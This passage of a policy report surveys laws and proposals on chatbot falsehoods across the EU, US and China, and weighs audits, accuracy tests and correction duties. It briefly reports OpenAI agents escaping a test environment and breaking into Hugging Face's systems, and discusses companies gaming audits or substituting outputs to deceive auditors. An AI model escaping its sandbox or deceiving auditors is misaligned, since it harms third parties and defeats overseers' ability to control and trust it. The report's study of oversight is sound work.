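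The July amendments link the two laws. The AI Office now supervises AI systems that are, or are built into, a designated platform or search engine, and the DSA risk assessment is the starting point for judging them. But officials may use information they gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

### The duty to keep personal data accurate

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes closest to a European duty of truth. It requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. National data-protection authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. The GDPR covers only information about identifiable living people, so it does not apply to a false claim about a vaccine.

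The privacy group noyb, based in Vienna, has brought two complaints against OpenAI under this rule. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Models tend to guess facts of this kind. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that it could block ChatGPT from giving it only by blocking other information about the person too.

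The second complaint, in March 2025, was much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, and included correct details about his children and home town. ChatGPT stopped giving this answer once it could search the web, but noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model.

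Both complaints depend on what counts as correcting a model. A company can fix a wrong entry in a database, but a model may contain no such entry and produce the error only when somebody asks. OpenAI can retrain the model, make it look the person up, or have it decline to answer. Declining stops the falsehood but doesn't provide the correct information, which is probably good enough for Holmen but less so for a public figure whom people have reason to ask about.

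In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT's answers about people were inaccurate, and OpenAI made the chatbot unavailable in Italy. Service resumed about four weeks later, after OpenAI gave people a way to have inaccurate information about themselves erased. OpenAI maintained that correcting the information was technically impossible, and the authority accepted erasure as a compromise.

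A task force of European data-protection authorities reported in May 2024 that warning users about ChatGPT's mistakes helps them avoid misreading its output but is not enough to comply with the GDPR's accuracy rule. That position is stricter than the one taken by the American court that relied on ChatGPT's warnings when it dismissed Mark Walters's defamation case. The rule may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. They were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

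### False speech and the First Amendment

An American version of these rules would have to comply with the First Amendment, which stops the government from restricting speech in most circumstances. The amendment does not restrict private companies, so OpenAI may impose any truth constraint it likes on ChatGPT, but a law requiring it to do so would raise a constitutional problem.

The leading case on false speech is United States v. Alvarez (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on lying about military medals by six votes to three. Four of the six accepted that the law can punish fraud, perjury and defamation because of the particular harm they do. They reasoned that if falsity alone were enough to justify punishment, the government could list subjects on which it would prosecute people for false statements. The other two thought the ban went too far but would have given the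 government more room to write a narrower one.

In 2013, Congress made it a crime to lie about military medals to obtain money or some other tangible benefit. A chatbot law that similarly targeted a specific harm might survive a court challenge. In a 2018 case, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. But a chatbot that gives the wrong deadline probably has no intent, so such a ban would fit a propagandist who orders false messages better than a company whose model made a mistake.

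California's experience shows how little room the First Amendment leaves for laws against deceptive AI content. In 2024 the state passed a law against materially deceptive AI content about elections. A federal judge blocked most of it that October, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment.

Companies might not always be able to rely on this protection, because courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it is speech. Even if a model has no right to speak, its users have a right to receive information, which could still protect the output.

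The government can more easily punish a company for what it says about its product. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system that summarized patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that the figure was probably wrong. Pieces denied any wrongdoing but agreed to be more open about its products' accuracy. Because the case was about the advertised error rate, a company that promised nothing would have been harder to pursue.

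### The order against "woke AI"

One American rule requires chatbots to be truthful, but it covers only those the federal government buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and its developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments.

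Agencies enforce the order through their contracts. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the breach, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the company for removing the system. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on how to write these terms and what documents to ask for. Companies can show compliance by disclosing information such as their system prompts and test results. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a maximum error rate.

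The first principle is sensible, and the part about uncertainty would discourage guessing if agencies tested for it. The second is a problem because the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, and treats concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. Researchers study both concepts, and a model that accurately summarized their findings might satisfy the first principle but appear to break the second. The agency buying the model would decide which principle mattered more. The order's direct reach is small, since a company can decline to sell to the government or offer it a separate version. But a company that sells one model to everybody may find it simpler to change the model for everyone.

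### State laws on severe risks

California, New York and Illinois have passed the best-known American laws on advanced AI, all of which address severe risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". That means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage, through, for example, a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law also forbids developers to make materially false statements about these risks, but it doesn't regulate the accuracy of their chatbots' answers.

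New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and similarly requires safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly independent reviews of the largest developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A developer could comply with all three laws even if its chatbot routinely told users the wrong congressional district.

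The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked officials to identify state laws that force AI models to alter "truthful outputs", and to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices would override them.

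That argument could matter for falsehoods, because a state that made chatbots correct an answer would have to defend its view of the truth against the federal government's. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* that New York had opened registration for developers by November 2026, so the federal campaign had not stopped that law from going ahead.

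### Accuracy and state values in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to chatbots offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires companies to take effective measures to make their output more accurate and reliable, and Article 7 requires them to improve the truthfulness of their training data. Article 4 also requires them to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image, along with "false and harmful" information.

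An earlier draft would have required all chatbot output to be true and accurate. The final version requires effective measures instead, presumably because no company could have complied with the draft.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is the main enforcer. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. When the company discovers illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. A technical standard from February 2024 sets targets for the tests. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot meet the targets by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

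On most questions, such as the boiling point of water or whether a supposed cancer cure works, a Chinese chatbot can meet both demands. The demands conflict when the accurate answer is politically unacceptable. In June 1989, for example, the Chinese army killed large numbers of people while suppressing the protests centred on Tiananmen Square. A chatbot that says so risks breaking the rule on state values, and DeepSeek has usually declined to answer. The same pressure may be one reason NewsGuard found Chinese chatbots so poor at debunking false claims related to China.

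Chinese companies' stricter duty concerns political content. A Hangzhou court made this fairly explicit in a ruling reported in January 2026, when it rejected a claim from a user who had received false information about a college campus from a chatbot. The court reasoned that companies have a strict duty to keep out content that the law prohibits, but need only take reasonable steps against ordinary mistakes. On ordinary mistakes, Chinese companies are in much the same position as European companies whose chatbots produce false statements about a person.

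### Where the rules leave gaps

These laws deal mostly with the first and last of the five claims in the charge, the false statement and the missing constraint. They deal least with belief. The EU's ban on manipulation comes closest to addressing it, but applies only if there is also a harmful decision. Ordinary users are also largely free to repeat a chatbot's falsehoods, except in China, where it is a crime to knowingly spread false reports of disasters or epidemics.

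| Regime | Chatbot states a falsehood | People meet it | They believe it | They pass it on | A constraint is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No accuracy duty for ordinary chatbots | Labels and marks | Only harmful manipulation | Private users exempt | Duties for the most capable models; safeguards against sexual images |
| EU Digital Services Act | Only as part of a systemic risk | Large platforms and search engines must reduce risks | Not covered | Platforms must assess how they spread posts | Companies must assess major features before release |
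| GDPR | Only about living people | Not covered | Not covered | Private users exempt | "Every reasonable step" to correct errors |
| US "woke AI" order | Only in models that agencies buy | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Contract terms |
| US consumer protection law | Only a company's claims about its product | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Only if the company misled customers about it |
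| California, New York and Illinois laws | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Only for severe risks |
| Chinese rules | Measures to improve accuracy, and a ban on "false and harmful" content | Registration and removal | Not covered | Criminal law covers some rumours | Tests before release, with political content the priority |

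## What further oversight would do

Most gaps in these laws concern everyday wrong answers, which don't defame anyone or cause a catastrophe. Proposals to fill the gaps range from a general duty of truthfulness to narrow rules about voting dates. Few governments have tried any of them on chatbots, so the evidence about their effects comes mainly from experiments, voluntary measures and older laws on online falsehood.

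### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues want companies to have a legal duty to reduce what they call "careless speech". A chatbot produces careless speech when an average user would reasonably take its answer to a factual question as true, and the answer contains a wrong or invented fact, leaves out vital context, relies on one school of thought in a well-established debate, shows no doubt where evidence is thin, or cites a source that does not support it. In December 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing explained why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted, although he never had been. Bing had confused him with Donald Trump, and it linked to a newspaper article about both men.

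The concept is wider than falsehood and would cover some of the conversations in which GPT-4o used accurate but selective facts to promote conspiracy theories. Wachter and colleagues worry less about glaring errors than about subtle ones that only an expert would notice. Each does little harm, but people repeat them, new models learn from the repetitions, and majority accounts gradually crowd out others.

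The duty would require companies to align their models with the facts, draw on a representative range of sources, and report to public institutions and civil society on how they do so. According to the University of Oxford (2024), companies would also explain their post-training and prompt instructions, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into answers. No single public or private body would have the final word on what is true. Companies would consult local stakeholders on contentious topics, and the public would help decide on guardrails.

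The duty mainly addresses the false statement and the missing constraint, although confidence scores might also affect what people believe. The experiment with a truth constraint suggests that companies could comply at least partly. But a court would struggle to decide whether an answer about the causes of a war relied too heavily on one school of historians. Wachter and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about which answers are careless, but they still want a broad duty because a narrow one would miss the slow harms. A regulator could still enforce the procedural parts, such as consulting and reporting, but a company might do both conscientiously and still release a chatbot that guesses.

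### A standard against negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a narrower standard. It would hold AI systems responsible for "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. The standard doesn't depend on what the system intended or whether anyone was harmed, because both are hard to establish.

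To judge a statement, evaluators first estimate how likely it is to be true, using everything now known. They then ask whether AI systems of the time could have done better with the information available. One method is to have a group of reference models score the same statement. The statement counts as negligent only if the evaluators and the reference models both score it below a threshold. With a threshold of 20%, a statement that the evaluators give a 1% chance of being true is negligent if the reference models give it 5%, but an excusable mistake if they give it 60%.

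By this standard, Grok's first answer naming Edward Crabtree was probably negligent. Evans and colleagues excuse a system misled by a source only if it had good reason to trust that source, and experts had already exposed the hoax site. The claim about the Chinese cargo plane is a harder case because two established news outlets and six of eleven chatbots got it wrong. This is a weakness of the method, since a fault that most models share can look normal. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could train their own reference models, though this would be expensive.

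Under one proposal, certification bodies would test a system before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on complaints about individual statements afterwards. The developer or whoever instructed the system, depending on who caused the failure, would face penalties that rise steeply with the severity of the falsehood.

| | Duty to tell the truth | Negligent-falsehood standard |
|---|---|---|
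| What officials examine | How the company builds and explains its model | Single statements and the system's overall record |
| Accurate but misleading answers | Covered | Not covered at first |
| Disputed questions | Consultation and a range of sources | Any view allowed, with suitable doubt |
| Main weakness | Hard to say when a company has broken it | Needs a body that rules on truth |

Evans and colleagues leave out misleading true statements because a vague rule would be hard to apply fairly. They expect users to catch these by asking follow-up questions, such as whether a day's research would change their minds. This works only if users think to ask and the chatbot answers honestly.

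### Who would decide what is true

Some questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, have no settled answer. Evans and colleagues would let a chatbot take either side if it acknowledged the disagreement, and would penalize it only for overconfidence. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They also want adjudicators to treat their rulings as provisional, because they fear political interests could capture the process and use it for censorship or propaganda.

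That fear has some basis in how governments have dealt with online falsehood. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) examined 409 laws, proposals and policies from 1995 to 2025 and found that 104 of them let a designated body decide whether information is true. Ministers or administrators usually make the first decision. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down rules that would have let an official unit identify false information about the Indian government, and in November 2025 Mongolia's Constitutional Court struck down a criminal ban on false information. By contrast, the paper found no court that had struck down a law regulating how platforms manage risks.

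This modestly favours rules about a company's procedures over rulings on single statements. There are only two court decisions, many platform laws are too new to have faced a serious challenge, and Australia abandoned a platform bill in 2024 after opposition over free speech. Most of the older laws also restrict what people may say. Evans and colleagues argue that a standard for AI is less dangerous because people would remain free to dispute the official view. Free-speech advocates could reply that this freedom is worth less if the chatbots people consult all have to repeat that view.

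The other proposals require fewer decisions about what is true. An auditor has to grade answers, but can publish the reasons for the grades and leave out disputed questions. Disclosure rules require no grading.

### Accuracy tests before release

A regulator could require companies to measure how often a new chatbot states falsehoods and to release it only once the rate is low enough. OpenAI's sycophantic update is the best argument for such a rule, since a relevant test might have caught the problem before release.

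Evans and colleagues point out that if a system states a negligent falsehood in response to one input in 1,000, the test would need thousands of inputs to measure that rate, so software would have to do some of the grading. The questions would also have to resemble what people ask, which is hard to arrange before anyone has used the product.

A company might also submit something different from what the public gets. Testers often reach a model through an API, a connection meant for software developers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns against assuming that the results hold for the chatbot itself. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports the same problem and found that the "same" model could differ from one date to another. A certificate issued in March may therefore be weak evidence about the chatbot people use in June.

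Companies could object that such tests would delay useful products and favour large firms that can afford them. A regulator could exempt small services and require a new test only after a major change, but xAI's changes to Grok's instructions show that a small edit can do great damage.

### Standing audits with published results

Audits that continue after release would catch some of those later changes. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) calls independent monitoring essential and says the broadcasters are looking for ways to repeat their research on a rolling basis. An auditor would test the main chatbots every few months by the same method and publish the results for each product. This would give companies a reason to reduce false statements, and users might believe fewer of them if they learned which chatbots to doubt. The improvement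 in the BBC's figures between its two rounds is encouraging, but nobody knows whether publicity caused it.

Demand for outside scrutiny has grown in 2026. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, reports that more than 100 AI experts signed a letter seeking more independent oversight of leading companies, though the letter did not specifically concern falsehoods. Belli (2026), who co-founded a team on the ethics of machine learning at Twitter, writes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that social media companies let outside researchers see internal data, but American law did not require it, so the companies could withdraw access whenever they liked. Chatbot companies' terms of service may also forbid the automated questioning that a large audit needs. A law could protect auditors who conduct such audits responsibly.

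A company that knows an audit's questions can train its model to answer those well without changing anything else. Auditors can make this harder by writing new questions for each round, keeping them secret until the round ends, and asking them through ordinary accounts. They could repeat a few old questions to measure change over time.

Companies could also falsify the evidence they give auditors. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that sometimes reported a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Access to the model's internal signals was decisive in detecting the substitution. Extra queries and computing power mattered more than access when the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently. The manipulation test used small models that sort data into categories, so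 its results may not carry over to chatbots. It suggests that auditors need deeper access when they have reason to suspect cheating, though they can check answers against public facts without knowing any of the company's secrets.

The terms of access also matter. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published. An accuracy audit on those terms would give the company too much control over what the public learned.

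### What a sample of real conversations would show

Even a well-protected audit uses questions that the auditor chose. Access to real conversations would let researchers study the questions people ask chatbots themselves, and count how many people were told something false.

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 conversations at random from a month's use of a chatbot, and fact-checkers find a serious falsehood in 30 of them. They defined "serious" beforehand as likely to make someone lose money, health or a vote. The estimated rate is 3%. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples, is √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.54 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 2% to 4%.

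A regulator could do several things with that result:

- **Estimate the scale.** If the chatbot had 100 million conversations that month, between about 2 million and 4 million contained a serious falsehood.
- **Enforce a limit.** The company would clearly have exceeded a limit of 1%. With a limit of 3%, the regulator would need a larger sample to decide.
- **Check a remedy.** If the company changed its model and a second sample of 1,000 contained only 15 such conversations, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A fall from 30 to 25 could easily be chance.

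A test of ten chosen claims can do none of this. If a chatbot repeats three of the ten, the auditor has found three faults worth fixing. But the auditor picked those claims because they were false and spreading, so 30% is not an estimate of how often the chatbot misleads its users. Even if the ten were a random selection of all the false claims in circulation, the true rate at which the chatbot repeats such claims could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The small test is better for catching a new hoax quickly, since a random sample of a thousand conversations might not include any questions about Bondi Beach.

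If fact-checkers wrongly flagged 1% of the conversations that contained no serious falsehood, about 10 of the 30 flagged would be false alarms and the true rate would be nearer 2%, provided the checkers missed nothing. Two people should therefore check each serious finding independently. A thousand conversations are also too few to give a precise rate for most individual subjects. If 100 of them were about health and three of those contained a serious falsehood, the range for health would be about 0.6% to 8.5%, so a regulator concerned about medicine would have to draw extra health conversations.

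Privacy is the most serious objection, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell their friends. Evans and colleagues suggest checking a system's first few hundred conversations after release for falsehoods, if the users consent. Requiring consent may distort the sample, since people with the most sensitive questions are probably the least likely to give it. The company could instead remove names and other identifying details, let approved fact-checkers read the conversations only in a secure system, and publish only totals. Some conversations would still identify the user, so the auditor would have to exclude them and report how many it excluded.

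This kind of audit is also hard to game. The test questions are ones users asked, so a company can honestly improve its score only by giving better answers or refusing more often. The auditor should therefore count needless refusals too, and must draw the sample itself rather than leave that to the company.

### Public system prompts

A rule on system prompts would require companies to publish every version of the instructions they give a chatbot, with the date of each change. It would target prompts that lack a needed constraint or contain a harmful instruction that somebody has added. xAI had promised to publish Grok's prompts, but one line that it blamed for the July 2025 posts did not appear in any version it had published. Voluntary publication is therefore not enough, and a regulator would need the power to compare the published prompts with those in use.

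Companies can reasonably object that publishing instructions that protect against misuse would help people get around them. They could file those instructions confidentially with the regulator and publish the rest. A company could still avoid scrutiny by training a preference into the model instead of writing it in the prompt. Publication would expose crude interference like that seen at xAI, but not a bias in the training data.

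### Duties to report and correct serious errors

A German case from 2013 offers a model for making companies correct their chatbots. Google's search box had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after the name of a food-supplement company's chairman. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google did not have to screen its suggestions in advance, but once it knew of a violation, it had to prevent similar violations in future. Wachter and colleagues think the equivalent for a chatbot would be retraining it to fix a known falsehood. They caution that the chairman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation, so the ruling may not extend to other errors.

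A new law could extend the duty to any serious falsehood that someone reports with good evidence. Full Fact found that models repeated claims it had already debunked, which suggests that publishing a correction online does not reliably stop models from repeating a falsehood. The company would have to correct the error, notify any users it could identify as having received it, and report large cases to a regulator. This would address the false statement itself and, when the correction reaches people in time, whether they believe and share it.

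Singapore has the longest record of official corrections among the cases Abbas and colleagues describe. Its 2019 law on online falsehoods had produced 146 correction orders in 92 cases by July 2026. Most required a correction notice and left the original statement available. That is gentler than removal, but Abbas and colleagues cannot tell whether readers notice or accept the corrections. Officials have repeatedly targeted a few people and organizations, perhaps because those targets reoffended or because the government was selective.

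A politician could similarly report a true but embarrassing answer as false. The duty would be safer if it covered only errors that can be proved from a public record, such as a court judgment or a drug recall, though it would then miss many political falsehoods. Letting the company contest a complaint before an independent body would also make the duty safer.

The threshold for reporting falsehoods would have to depend on how many people received the error as well as how badly it could hurt each of them. Otherwise, a wrong registration deadline given to 50,000 voters would never have to be reported. California's reporting rules are mainly about death, injury and catastrophe, and Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger them.

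### Special rules before elections

Singapore bans online election advertising containing realistic but false depictions of candidates. The ban applies to advertisements, but a chatbot is more likely to mislead voters by getting a date or name wrong. A rule for chatbots could require companies, for two months before a vote, to check answers about registration, polling places and candidates against official lists, link to the election office, and correct errors within a day.

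The errors that testers found before the US midterms, including the late registration deadline Claude gave for Michigan, are a good reason to regulate chatbots' answers about elections. Google and OpenAI restricted election answers in 2024, which shows that companies can impose temporary rules. But a chatbot that declines every election question is little use to voters, and a government might write the rules to protect itself from criticism. Both risks are smaller if the law covers only voting procedures and official candidate lists, and counts unnecessary refusals as failures.

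Tuning a model to the test is mostly harmless on these subjects, because the number of deadlines and districts is limited, and a company that taught its chatbot all of them would have achieved the law's purpose. Officials sometimes make mistakes, and courts change the rules at short notice, so the chatbot should give the date of its information.

### Models that anyone can change

All these proposals work best when a company runs the chatbot. Once someone has downloaded a model, they can remove its guardrails, write a new system prompt and run it on their own computer. A certificate for the original version is not reliable evidence about the altered one. There are no central logs to sample, and the developer cannot send a correction to people it does not know about. The developer could still be required to test the version it released and publish its known faults, and auditors would find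 that version easier to examine than a closed one.

Regulators could place the remaining duties on whoever offers an altered model to the public. Evans and colleagues mention that a standard might apply throughout an app store, which could refuse chatbots that had not passed a test. That would protect many ordinary users, but it would not protect them from a propagandist who runs a model privately and publishes only the text.

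In that case, the law has to deal with the publisher. The libel-style rule that Marcus suggested in his essay for Communications of the ACM would cover anyone who produced misinformation with enough malice and in enough volume, whether or not they used a model. But it would also let courts decide what is true in politics, and they would be judging people's speech, which has stronger protection than a chatbot's.
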